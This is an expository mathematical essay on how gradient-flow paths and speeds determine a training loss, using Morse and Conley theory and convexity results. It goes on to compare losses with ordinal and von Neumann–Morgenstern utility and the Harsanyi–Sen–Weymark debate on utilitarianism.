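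Luo and colleagues derive their own formula from noisy training on quadratic losses, assuming the curvatures and the noise follow certain power laws. Neither derivation proves that noise accounts for the whole correction in language models, but together they explain why the schedule's shape matters, although it would not under gradient flow.

### Time changes that simplify a flow

Relabelling time can also make a flow easier to analyse. In the modified flow of Chen and Muñoz Ewald, the outputs move in a straight line to the correct answers. For N training examples with Q outputs each, this requires the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the QN outputs change with each parameter, to have rank QN. Then, for every small change in the outputs, some small change in the parameters produces it. The network therefore needs at least QN parameters.

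With a squared-error loss, the outputs move along a straight line under the modified flow even before time is relabelled, and relabelling only makes their speed constant. The line is straight because the gradient is multiplied by a matrix, which generally changes the path through parameter space. Chen and Muñoz Ewald prove that ordinary gradient flow can be deformed continuously into the modified flow without moving any critical point. This is a much weaker relation than sharing a path, and it does not imply that the outputs move in a straight line under ordinary gradient flow.

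The rank condition fails at one point in the two-factor model, which has output w₁w₂ and correct output 1. Its Jacobian, (w₂, w₁), has rank 1 everywhere except at (0, 0). From (0.5, −0.5), the output moves from −0.25 towards 1 at a constant speed that would bring it there at time 1. But at time 0.2 the parameters reach (0, 0), where the rank and the velocity are both zero. Chen and Muñoz Ewald give a general formula for the deviation from a straight line when the rank drops.

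In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, the time change connects two kinds of flow. The main example is a linear network that multiplies a matrix W by a vector w, so that its predictions depend only on the product β = Ww. Gradient flow on W and w moves β, but not by a mirror flow in the original time. If the two layers start out balanced, in the sense that WᵀW = wwᵀ, the motion obeys

∇²F(β)·dβ/dt = −G(β)·∇L(β)

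where F(β) = (2/3)‖β‖^(3/2), ∇²F is its matrix of second derivatives, and G(β) = ‖β‖^(1/2). Without G, this would be a mirror flow. G is a positive number everywhere except at β = 0, so a clock that runs at rate G removes it.

The endpoint depends on F but not on G. For a convex loss that depends on β through a linear map, if the minimizers form a flat set such as a line or plane, the flow converges to the minimizer closest to the starting point, as measured by the Bregman divergence derived from F. If the flow starts very near zero, it ends close to the minimizer of smallest length.

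The clock would stall if β reached zero, because G is zero there. The proof assumes that the initial loss is lower than the loss at β = 0, and since the loss never rises, the run cannot reach that point. *Optimization by Reparametrization* mentions the change of clock in a remark but finds no apparent advantage over studying the original equation. Analyzing that equation directly also shows that the loss approaches its minimum at a rate of at least 1/t in the original time, which cannot be concluded from the path alone.

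### Comparing runs at equal loss

Along a gradient-flow path, the loss keeps falling until the run reaches a critical point, so each loss value occurs at only one point on the path. To test whether two training runs from the same start differ only in speed, one can therefore compare their parameters at equal loss instead of equal time. If the runs share a path, the parameters should agree, apart from small errors due to finite steps.

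Singh made such a comparison on four hyperspectral scenes, images that record many wavelengths of light at each point. The model was a product of two matrices. The learning rules included Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, and scalar-Adam, which uses one estimate for all parameters and is therefore close to a pure change of speed. Two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates provided a baseline for the distance that finite steps alone can cause.

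Gradient descent and scalar-Adam agreed in all sixteen pairs of runs on the two main scenes. Adam's solutions remained far from those of gradient descent on all four scenes. Lowering Adam's learning rate reduced the distance only until it levelled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the baseline distance. A difference in speed cannot explain such a gap at equal loss.

Singh also trained nine learning rules to recover a 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. All reached a training loss below 10⁻⁷. Adam's recovery error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude, while gradient descent and scalar-Adam could both get below 0.32. Muon could too, although it reshapes the gradient and so would not be expected to follow gradient descent's path. Similar recovery errors are therefore weak evidence of a shared path. The distances between solutions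 on the hyperspectral scenes are stronger evidence, but the runs were compared at only one value of the loss, and the models are much simpler than a language model.

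## How much of the loss the paths determine

Every increasing transformation of a loss preserves its gradient-flow paths, but other changes can preserve them too. Two losses can share all their paths and still rank two models differently. Although engineers already know the loss they train on, reconstructing it from the paths is useful because any feature the paths don't determine had no influence on where gradient flow went.

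### Losses that share every path

Suppose that two losses L and M, both with locally Lipschitz gradients, have the same paths from every starting point. A run that starts at a critical point stays there, so L and M must have the same critical points. From any other point, the two runs leave in the same direction. One moves along −∇L and the other along −∇M, so the gradients differ only by a positive factor c, which may vary from point to point:

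∇M = c·∇L

A curve within a level set of L is perpendicular to ∇L, and therefore to ∇M, so M is constant on each connected piece of the level set. Here, connected means that a curve of finite length within the level set joins any two points of the piece. In a small enough neighbourhood of a noncritical point, each value of L corresponds to a single connected piece, so M = f(L) for some function f whose derivative is c.

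The converse also holds. If L and M have the same critical points, and ∇M is a positive multiple of ∇L everywhere else, then L and M have the same paths, because the change-of-clock argument works for any positive factor on the gradient.

This argument doesn't link separate pieces of the same level set, so f may differ from one piece to the next. If every level set is connected, a single f works everywhere, and the paths determine the complete ranking of parameter settings. This is true of the quadratic (x² + 4y²)/2, whose level sets are single ellipses. But each level set of the one-parameter loss x² is a pair of separate points. Multiplying x² by 10 only for positive x raises the loss at 1 above the loss at −2 without changing any path.

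### A loss with two minima

With more than one parameter, the freedom shows up when a loss has several minima. Take

L = (x² − 1)² + y²

This loss has minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), where L = 0, and a saddle at (0, 0), where L = 1. Each level set above L = 1 is one closed curve around both minima. The level set at L = 1 is a figure eight that crosses itself at the saddle. Below that, each level set is two ovals, one around each minimum.

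Let M equal L everywhere except inside the right-hand loop of the figure eight, and inside that loop let

M = L − 5(1 − L)³

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to L is 1 + 15(1 − L)², which is positive, so the paths stay the same. On the loop, where L = 1, the new formula has value 1, first derivative 1 and second derivative 0, as L does. M is therefore twice continuously differentiable across the join.

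| Point | L | M | Factor on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left minimum, (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left slope, (−1, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saddle, (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right slope, (1, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.125 | 4.75 |
| Right minimum, (1, 0) | 0 | −5 | 16 |

The two minima have the same value under L, but under M the right one is lower by 5. Even the point (1, 0.71), partway up the right-hand slope, has a lower M than the left minimum. Applying the same formula inside the left loop would lower the left minimum instead. Other formulas can give the right minimum any value below 1. It cannot reach 1, because the loss falls throughout a run from just right of the saddle to this minimum.

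Flow paths therefore do not determine which of two minima is lower, so they do not determine a full ranking of points by loss. L and M have the same basins, so each starting point leads to the same model under both. The depth of a minimum can affect the outcome only if something other than gradient flow, such as noise in the gradients, moves a run from one basin to another.

The paths determine more about a minimum's shape than about its depth. At (1, 0), the curvatures of L in the x and y directions are 8 and 2, and those of M are 128 and 32. Both pairs have the ratio 4, which controls how paths bend as they near the minimum.

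The example does not depend on the jump in the third derivative of M at the join. Subtracting 5·exp(1 − 1/(1 − L)) instead of 5(1 − L)³ inside the loop gives M derivatives of every order and keeps its right-hand minimum at −5.

If M had to be analytic, as L is, the minima would tie under M as well. A function is analytic if a power series gives its values around every point, and the values of an analytic function on one small region determine it everywhere else. The function f inside each loop would therefore have to continue the f that holds just outside the figure eight, so both loops would have the same f. Networks built from tanh and similar smooth functions have analytic losses on a finite dataset, while networks built from ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, do not. But the ranking then depends on an assumption about the formula for the loss, and no one can confirm that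 assumption from the paths, because the non-analytic M above has exactly the same ones.

### The branches of a loss

The Reeb graph is a convenient way to picture this freedom. It is formed by collapsing each connected piece of each level set to a point. For the two-minimum loss, the graph is shaped like an upside-down Y. The two lower ends are the minima, their branches meet at the saddle, and a single branch continues upwards.

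Losses with the same paths can differ only in the heights they assign to the points of this graph. The heights must still increase up every branch. The branches must also join smoothly at the saddle's level, because ordinary points on the figure eight border both a loop and the region outside it.

If L is lower at p than at q, and L never increases along some continuous route from q to p, then every loss with the same training paths is also lower at p. The route doesn't have to be a training path, and it can run along level sets. On every route between the two minima, L rises to at least 1, so the paths don't determine which minimum is lower.

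Such routes can determine which of two points has the higher loss even when no run connects them. For example, a loss might have three minima in a row, with a saddle A at height 1 between the first two and a saddle B at height 2 between the last two. No gradient-flow path leads from B to A, since runs that start beside a saddle descend to the minima on either side. But a level set at height 1.5 has a piece that surrounds the first two minima. A route can drop from B to this piece, follow it round and then drop to A. A is therefore lower than B in every loss with these paths.

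### Rearranging critical values

Morse theory, which studies shapes through functions on them, allows more freedom than this. A Morse function is a smooth function whose critical points have no direction that is flat to second order. The index of a critical point is the number of independent directions in which the function curves downward, so a minimum has index 0. *Morse theory for manifolds with boundary* (2012) credits Thom, Milnor and Smale with the theorem that one can alter a Morse function, without adding critical points, so that critical points of lower index always have lower values.

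The basic step takes two critical points in a region that contains no others. If no trajectory of the gradient that leads to or from one also leads to or from the other, the two values can be chosen freely. *Embedded Morse theory and relative splitting of cobordisms of manifolds* (2013) follows Milnor's proof, which replaces the function F with

G = Ψ(F, μ)

Here μ is constant along every trajectory but takes different values near the two critical points, and Ψ increases with F. Along a trajectory only F varies, so G rises wherever F does. The choice of Ψ determines the values of G at the two critical points. *Link concordance implies link homotopy* (2025) has a similar theorem, in which the vector field stays fixed while a family of functions, all compatible with it, reverses the order of two critical values.

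This procedure could put saddle A above saddle B, although no loss with the same gradient-flow paths can. The gradient of G accounts for the difference:

∇G = (∂Ψ/∂F)·∇F + (∂Ψ/∂μ)·∇μ

The second term is at right angles to ∇F, so G still decreases along the old paths. But they are no longer the steepest way down, and gradient flow on G leaves them. Changing the metric, which defines lengths and angles and so determines which direction is steepest, can restore the old paths. *From Morse Functions to Lefschetz Fibrations on Cotangent Bundles* (2025) describes rearrangement as a deformation through functions that have the same gradient under different metrics. Plain gradient descent uses one fixed metric, so it cannot restore the paths this way.

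In the two-minimum example, μ can be 0 throughout the left loop and 1 throughout the right. Its gradient is then zero inside both loops, so the second term vanishes. That is why a fixed metric allows the two minima to change places but does not allow the saddles A and B to do so.

Charles Conley's work on flows uses still less information. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* states his theorem that any flow on a compact metric space splits into a chain recurrent part and a gradient-like part. A point is chain recurrent if the flow can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges. *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2000) describes the accompanying Lyapunov function, which strictly decreases along every orbit outside the chain recurrent set. For a gradient flow with a few isolated critical points, the recurrent parts are those points. The flow partially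 orders them, placing one above another if a chain of paths leads down from the first to the second.

*Morse Theory of Attractors via Lyapunov Functions* (2010) constructs Lyapunov functions that are constant on each of the parts and increase from one part to the next, with the parts numbered in an order that respects the flow. For the two-minimum loss, the saddle must come last, but either minimum can come first. Conley's order also leaves A and B unranked. With a fixed metric, gradient-flow paths thus determine more than which critical points are downstream of others, but less than a complete ranking.

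### What timing adds

The freedom in the loss shrinks quickly once the speed of travel is available along with the direction. For runs from every starting point in a connected parameter space, the possibilities are:

| Information about the runs | Losses that fit |
|---|---|
| Paths | an increasing function of L on each branch, joined smoothly |
| Paths, if every level set is connected | f(L), with one increasing f |
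| Paths and speeds, in an unknown unit of time | aL + b, with a > 0 |
| Paths and exact speeds | L + b |

The last row follows because the velocity is −∇L. Knowing it everywhere means knowing the gradient everywhere, and two functions with the same gradient on a connected space differ by a constant. The difference in loss between two points on one path is even easier to find. Along a run,

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² = −(speed)²

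so the fall in loss over any stretch is the integral of the squared speed, as Boulmezaoud, Cieutat and Daniilidis (2017), in *Gradient flows, second order gradient systems and convexity*, note. On the quadratic (x² + 4y²)/2, the run from (1, 1) has squared speed exp(−2t) + 16·exp(−8t). Its integral over all time is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is the loss at the start.

Timing also distinguishes the losses L and M from the previous example. Suppose one run starts just to the left of the saddle and another just to the right. Under L, each run's squared speed adds up over time to about 1. Under M, the total is about 1 for the left run and 6 for the right, so M's right minimum must be about 5 lower than its left one.

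Suppose the unit of time is unknown, perhaps because a record of the run includes its steps but not its constant learning rate. Speeds then determine the gradient only up to a positive factor a, and the loss L only up to aL + b, where b is any constant. In expected-utility theory, an agent's preferences determine its utilities to the same extent. The totals 1 and 6 are now known only up to the common factor a, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

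Giving each run its own clock with its own unknown unit adds no freedom in the two-minimum example. The factor c between the gradients would then be constant along every path, and it is already constant on every connected piece of a level set. Moving alternately along paths and level sets leads from any non-critical point to any other, so c must be the same everywhere. With one parameter the argument fails, because critical points cut the line into separate intervals, and each interval can have its own factor.

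### A single run

All of this assumes runs from every starting point, but a real training project has a few at most. A single path determines the order of the losses along it, because the loss falls from each point to the next. With exact timing, it also determines the gradient at each point on the path and the differences between the losses there. It doesn't determine the loss anywhere else, except that the loss must match the gradient along the path.

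The quadratic shows how little this can be. The run from (1, 1) follows the curve y = x⁴, and the loss

(x² + 4y²)/2 − 3(y − x⁴)²

has the same gradient as the quadratic at every point of this curve, since the subtracted term and its gradient are both zero there. From (1, 1), gradient flow on the two losses gives the same timed trajectory, which approaches (0, 0). But the new loss curves downward in the y direction at (0, 0), where its curvature is −2 instead of 4. The endpoint is now a saddle, and along the y-axis the loss falls without limit. Even a perfectly timed run therefore cannot show whether it is approaching a minimum. A second run from a slightly different start would show it, because under the new loss almost every such run eventually veers away from (0, 0).

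### Speed without direction

Suppose instead that an observer knows the speed of gradient flow at every point but not its direction. The speed is ‖∇L‖, a single number at each point, while the full gradient has one number per parameter. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Boulmezaoud and colleagues prove that the speed determines a loss up to a constant if the loss is known to be convex, twice continuously differentiable and bounded below.

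Their proof differentiates the flow equation once more, which gives

d²θ/dt² = ∇(‖∇L‖²/2)

The acceleration depends only on the speeds, so both losses have the same equation of motion. This equation has many solutions from each starting point, one for each initial velocity, but for a convex loss only one of them gradually comes to rest. That solution is the gradient flow of both losses, so their gradients agree at the starting point. Since the starting point can be any point, the gradients agree everywhere.

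*Determination of (unbounded) convex functions via Crandall-Pazy directions* (Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García, 2025) outlines a shorter argument that compares the two losses along one path. Along the gradient flow of L, L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². M falls at the rate ∇M·∇L, which is at most ‖∇M‖·‖∇L‖ and therefore at most ‖∇L‖², so M never falls faster than L. Convexity ensures that both losses approach their lowest possible values along this path, so the total fall in M is no greater than the total fall in L. Following the flow of M gives the opposite inequality, so the two totals are equal. Every point is therefore equally far above the lowest possible value under both losses.

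Without the condition that the losses are bounded below, two losses whose gradients have the same length everywhere can differ by more than a constant. For example, (x² + 4y²)/2 and (x² − 4y²)/2 have gradients (x, 4y) and (x, −4y), which have the same length everywhere, but the first loss has a minimum at (0, 0) and the second has a saddle there. The second is neither convex nor bounded below. Convexity alone is not enough, because x and −x are both convex and both have slope 1 everywhere.

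The speeds can sometimes show that a loss is convex. *A convexity criterion via the De Giorgi slope* (Boulmezaoud, Daniilidis and Lê, 2026) proves that a continuously differentiable function that is bounded below is convex if its gradient length, raised to some power of at least 1, is convex. The quadratic (x² + 4y²)/2 has squared speed x² + 16y², which is convex. It is therefore the only twice continuously differentiable loss, up to an added constant, that is bounded below and has these speeds.

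The speeds of gradient flow alone may not determine a convex loss that has no lower bound. For example, the losses x and −x both give speed 1 everywhere. Daniilidis, Salas and Tapia-García show that the velocity of gradient flow on such a loss tends to the same limit from every start. For convex losses whose gradients are locally Lipschitz, the speeds and this limiting velocity together determine the loss up to a constant. The limit is −1 for x and +1 for −x. According to *An application of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* (2025), a continuously differentiable convex function whose gradient has the same length everywhere must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The theorem doesn't cover the distance to a minimum, which has slope 1 everywhere else but isn't differentiable at the minimum.

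Measured speeds are never exact, so we need to know whether a small error in them can allow a large error in the loss. *The slope robustly determines convex functions* (Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy, 2023) bounds the error in the loss for convex losses that have a minimum. Suppose a second convex loss equals the quadratic at (0, 0), and its slope exceeds the quadratic's by at most 0.0001 within a distance of √2. The paper's argument then implies that the second loss exceeds the quadratic by at most about 0.038 at (1, 1). This bound grows with the square root of the error in the slopes and does not depend on the number of parameters. A second bound is proportional to the error, but its constant is of the order of n^(n/2+1) for n parameters. For n = 100 that is 10¹⁰², so the second bound has no practical use for a neural network.

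Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity the speeds alone do not determine the loss up to a constant. *Determination of functions by metric slopes* (Daniilidis and Salas, 2021) covers continuous functions whose slope is finite everywhere and for which the points below any given height form a compact set, which in ordinary parameter space means closed and bounded. If two such functions have the same slopes everywhere and differ by the same constant at all critical points, they differ by that constant everywhere. *Descent modulus and applications* (Daniilidis, Miclo and Salas, 2022) extends the result to other measures of descent, including averages.

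Daniilidis and Salas also show why each condition is needed. The functions arctan(t) and −arctan(t) are bounded and have equal slopes, but they have no critical points at which to compare them. The result also fails if slopes can be infinite. The Cantor staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. Adding t to the staircase and to twice the staircase gives two functions with equal slopes that agree at their only critical point but nowhere else.

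The two-minimum loss shows why the critical values are necessary. We can change L by replacing (x² − 1)² with 2 − (x² − 1)² for 0 < x ≤ 1 and with 2 + (x² − 1)² for x > 1, leaving L unchanged for x ≤ 0. This reverses the sign of the x-derivative between 0 and 1 and leaves the length of the gradient unchanged everywhere. The three critical points are the same, but the value at (1, 0) is now 2 instead of 0. The only remaining minimum is at (−1, 0), and a run from (0.5, 0) now moves left instead of right, at the same initial speed.

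## The comparison with expected-utility theory

Economists call a utility function ordinal if it is unique up to increasing transformations and cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine ones. A training loss resembles an ordinal utility in that any increasing transformation of it leaves the gradient-flow paths unchanged. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is cardinal, but it corresponds to a single term of the loss, not the whole loss, because expected utility is a probability-weighted sum of the utilities of individual outcomes.

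### Ordinal utility

Suppose someone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. A utility function represents this ranking if it gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The numbers 0, 0.6 and 1 for coconuts, strawberries and bananas represent it, and so do their cubes, 0, 0.216 and 1.

Any two functions that represent the same ranking put the outcomes in the same order, with the same ties, so each is an increasing function of the other. Conversely, any increasing function of a representation also represents the ranking. Ordinal utility is therefore unique up to increasing transformation. A strawberry is more than halfway from a coconut to a banana in the first set of numbers but not in the second, and the ranking of the three fruits gives no reason to prefer either set.

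### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained a narrower class by considering preferences among lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is a lottery with one probability equal to 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, base the theory on four axioms:

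- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if one lottery is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same chance of a third.
- Continuity: if a first lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.

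The theory also treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. By the theorem, a preference ordering that satisfies these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes, and this function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

The utilities come from a calibration procedure that assigns the banana utility 1 and the coconut utility 0. The axioms imply that exactly one probability s makes the person indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. This probability is the strawberry's utility. Suppose it is 0.6, and the same procedure gives an apple a utility of 0.3.

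To find the utility of an even chance of a strawberry or an apple, we can use independence to replace each fruit with its equivalent lottery. The person now has a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 chance of a banana, and otherwise gets a coconut. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.45, which is also the expected utility of its outcomes. Since the person prefers a higher chance of the banana, ranking lotteries by expected utility matches the person's preferences.

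The same procedure shows why only affine freedom remains. Let v be another utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries correctly. Because a strawberry is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut,

v(strawberry) = 0.6·v(banana) + 0.4·v(coconut)

The same equation holds for every outcome x between the endpoints, with u(x), its utility on the original scale, in place of 0.6. Rearranging it gives

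v(x) = [v(banana) − v(coconut)]·u(x) + v(coconut)

This has the form au + b with a > 0. If v assigns 10 to the coconut and 30 to the banana, it must assign 22 to the strawberry.

Setting the utilities of two outcomes also fixes the utilities of outcomes better or worse than both. For example, if a coconut has utility 0, a banana has utility 1, and a banana is as good as a gamble with a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut, then grapes have utility 1/0.8, or 1.25.

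### Inside and outside the expectation

The affine restriction applies only to utilities of outcomes whose expected values must rank lotteries. The philosopher Greaves distinguishes two ideas in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. A function on lotteries represents an ordering if it assigns higher numbers to better lotteries. A function on outcomes expectationally represents the ordering if its expected values rank lotteries in that order.

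Take the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 again, and compare a strawberry for certain with an even chance of a coconut or a banana. Cubing the expected utility has a different effect from cubing the utilities before taking the expectation:

| Function of the lottery | Strawberry for certain | Even chance of the others | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, E[u] | 0.6 | 0.5 | strawberry |
| Its cube, (E[u])³ | 0.216 | 0.125 | strawberry |
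| Expected value of the cubes, E[u³] | 0.216 | 0.5 | gamble |

The cube of expected utility represents the original ordering of all lotteries, but the expectation of the cubed utilities does not, even though the cubed utilities still rank the three fruits correctly. Someone who maximized E[u³] would trade the strawberry for any chance of a banana above 21.6 percent, whereas the original person requires more than 60 percent.

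The level sets show the same difference. A lottery over the three fruits has two free probabilities, p for the banana and q for the strawberry. Its expected utility is p + 0.6q, so the level sets are parallel straight lines in the (p, q) plane. Cubing the expected utility keeps these lines and changes only the value on each. Cubing the utilities before taking the expectation changes the formula to p + 0.216q, which gives the lines a different slope.

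*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) defines the two classes formally. Only positive affine transformations of u can replace u inside the expectation, but the utility functions for the same lotteries are exactly the increasing functions of E[u]. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin) explains that every utility function on the lotteries either gives a mixture the weighted average of its components' values or is an increasing transformation of a function that does.

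Ratios of utility differences do have a definite meaning for choice under risk. The person is indifferent between the strawberry and the gamble when the odds of a banana against a coconut are 3 to 2. This is the ratio of the strawberry–coconut difference (0.6) to the banana–strawberry difference (0.4). The break-even odds are a feature of the preferences, so they are the same whether E[u] or (E[u])³ represents those preferences. With (E[u])³, however, the ratio of differences between the values of sure outcomes no longer gives the odds directly.

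Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt's standard measure of attitudes to risk illustrates the same point. For a utility u of an amount of money x, it equals −u″(x)/u′(x). The measure is 1/x for both log x and 2·log x + 3, but the exponential of log x is x, for which the measure is zero. d'Aspremont and Mongin note that the person's attitude to risk can be recovered from such a transformed utility only by first undoing the transformation.

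### A loss in place of expected utility

To compare this theory with training, suppose that the total loss is an average over training examples. A sum differs from it only by a constant factor. The parts then correspond as follows:

| Expected-utility theory | Training |
|---|---|
| Lottery | Parameter setting |
| Possible state of the world | Training example |
| Probability of the state | Weight of the example in the average |
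| Utility of the outcome in that state | Minus the loss on that example |
| Expected utility | Minus the total loss |

The total loss corresponds to expected utility, and the loss on one example corresponds to the utility of one outcome. An increasing transformation of the total loss preserves the ranking of parameter settings, just as cubing expected utility preserves the ranking of lotteries. A non-affine transformation of each example's loss can change the ranking of parameter settings. Both kinds of transformation occur in machine learning.

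The fruit example also applies to losses. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.4 on each of two examples, while another has a loss of 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Their average losses are 0.4 and 0.5, so the first model is better. If utility is 1 minus the loss, cubing the utilities replaces each loss ℓ with 1 − (1 − ℓ)³. The averages become 0.784 and 0.5, so the second model is now better.

Break-even odds also have a counterpart, the rate at which a rise in the loss on one example offsets a fall on another. When examples have equal weight, a rise of 0.1 exactly offsets a fall of 0.1. These rates determine the level sets of the total loss, so an increasing transformation of the total cannot change them.

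The formulas correspond exactly, but the correspondence is weaker as a description of training. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a ranking of every pair of lotteries. Gradient flow depends only on how each point compares with its immediate neighbours, and its paths do not always determine which of two separate minima is lower.

Gradient flow also involves no choice among lotteries. The calibration procedure varies probabilities continuously, whereas a training set usually has fixed weights and a network can achieve only certain combinations of losses on the examples. With fewer comparisons, more transformations can preserve the ranking. If the even chance of a coconut or a banana were the only gamble, any strawberry utility between 0.5 and 1 would explain the preference for the strawberry. Taking square roots, which changes 0.6 to about 0.77, would preserve that preference.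 For the same reason, a non-affine transformation of the example losses might preserve the ranking of a particular family of models.

Averaging parameters is not equivalent to mixing lotteries. In the two-factor model with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0. An even lottery between them has an expected loss of 0, but their average is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The loss therefore violates independence if averaging parameters counts as mixing. Speeds known up to a unit of time also determine a loss up to a positive affine transformation, but that result concerns the total loss and requires no lotteries.

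Averaging over data also differs from bearing a risk. Someone who takes a gamble receives only one of its possible outcomes, whereas a model makes an error on every training example, and training adds up all of these errors. Their average can estimate the expected error on a new example, but gradient flow can reduce that error without any agent having to bear it. In this respect, a training loss is closer to a sum of many people's well-being than to one person's expected utility.

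### The Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark dispute

The economist John Harsanyi connected sums over people with expected utility in 1955. His Aggregation Theorem assumes that the orderings of lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall all satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also assumes that one lottery is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The sum of people's expected utilities, with a suitable scale for each person, then represents the overall ordering.

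Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain where the sum comes from with two people, Ann and Bob. In one lottery, a coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, or gives both a coconut. In another, the toss gives exactly one of them their fruit and the other a coconut. Each person faces the same individual lottery in both cases, so the two are equally good overall. If W is overall utility, with Ann's outcome written first and W = 0 when both get coconuts, multiplying the expected utilities by two gives

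W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

The value of giving both people their fruit is the sum of the values of giving each person theirs alone. Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, which evaluates a situation by the sum of people's well-being.

Amartya Sen objected that nothing in the theorem shows that the utilities it adds measure well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with none, but the sum of their utilities is 4.47 rather than 3.16. Adding these utilities is therefore a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem needs a further premise, but they point out that it still links attitudes to risk with attitudes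 to inequality. If everyone has the same utility function, the theorem leads to utilitarianism when people are risk-neutral about well-being and to prioritarianism when they are risk-averse.

John Weymark, an economist who developed Sen's objection, emphasized that expected utility is only one representation of an ordering of lotteries. If one replaces each person's expected utility V with V³, the new numbers represent the same preferences, but the social formula becomes a sum of their cube roots. On this view, the formula's linearity comes from a choice of representation and has no ethical significance. Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare would only disguise the utilitarian character of the resulting policies. That reply does not explain why a person's attitude to risk should also measure how much that person's well-being increases.

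One defence of Harsanyi appeals to the theory of measurement. If numbers only have to order rods by length, any increasing transformation of them is permitted. But rods can also be laid end to end, and if the number for the combined rod must equal the sum of the numbers for the separate rods, only the unit can be chosen freely. The philosopher John Broome argued that lotteries have a comparable operation, mixing, and that a full description of preferences includes it, which makes expected-utility theory cardinal. Weymark summarizes this argument in an earlier version of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* and replies that his and Sen's criticism also applies to the fuller description.

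It is easy to see how such an extension could work. If a lottery's value is v = (E[u])³, an even mixture of lotteries with values v₁ and v₂ has the value

(0.5·v₁^(1/3) + 0.5·v₂^(1/3))³

This formula describes mixing as accurately as a weighted average does, though less simply. The defence therefore needs a reason why mixing must correspond to a weighted average. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, discusses a proposal by Broome and by Risse (2002, *Harsanyi’s ‘Utilitarian Theorem’ and Utilitarianism*). Weymark accepts that the proposal identifies a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds no normatively compelling case for cardinal utility in it.

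Weymark also argues that another proposal by Broome relies on strength of preference in addition to the expected-utility axioms. A strength-of-preference relation compares changes, such as exchanging a coconut for a strawberry and exchanging a strawberry for a banana. A further axiom can require these comparisons to agree with choices among even-chance lotteries, which would make utility differences measure strength of preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin call this approach question-begging because adopting the axiom comes close to assuming the disputed conclusion.

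Their own argument starts with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and that treats two lotteries as equally good whenever they are equally good for each person. Harsanyi's theorem then makes the same ranking a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. For two people with well-being w₁ and w₂, this means

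f(w₁ + w₂) = g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂)

where f is increasing and g₁ and g₂ are the weighted utilities. Taking one unit of well-being from the first person and giving it to the second leaves the total unchanged. The fall in g₁ must therefore equal the rise in g₂, wherever the two people start. If enough combinations of well-being are possible and the functions are continuous, this forces both to be straight lines. Well-being is then a positive affine transformation of utility.

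Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem depends heavily on its assumption about lotteries. In the square-root example, total well-being ranks (5, 5) and (10, 0) equally, but Harsanyi's sum does not, so the required extension cannot exist. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognize that one can reject either the expected-utility axioms for a social observer or the principle that carries individual rankings of lotteries over to the overall ranking. For anyone who accepts both, their theorem is a strong answer to Sen.

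Greaves questions whether there was a separate quantity of well-being for these theorems to describe. Without one, she argues, the additional well-being functions are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". She compares well-being to the size of cubic boxes. People may agree on which box is bigger without having settled whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Similarly, she suggests, people before the 1940s could say which lives were better, but their concept of well-being did not determine a single scale for how much better.

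On this account, Harsanyi could make the concept of well-being precise by choosing the scale that agrees with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility with temperature, which at first was unique only up to increasing transformation and became more definite as thermometry developed. Greaves considers it tentatively plausible that the concept of well-being had no determinate scale, or that its scale already agreed with theirs. She finds it less plausible that the concept had a determinate scale different from theirs.

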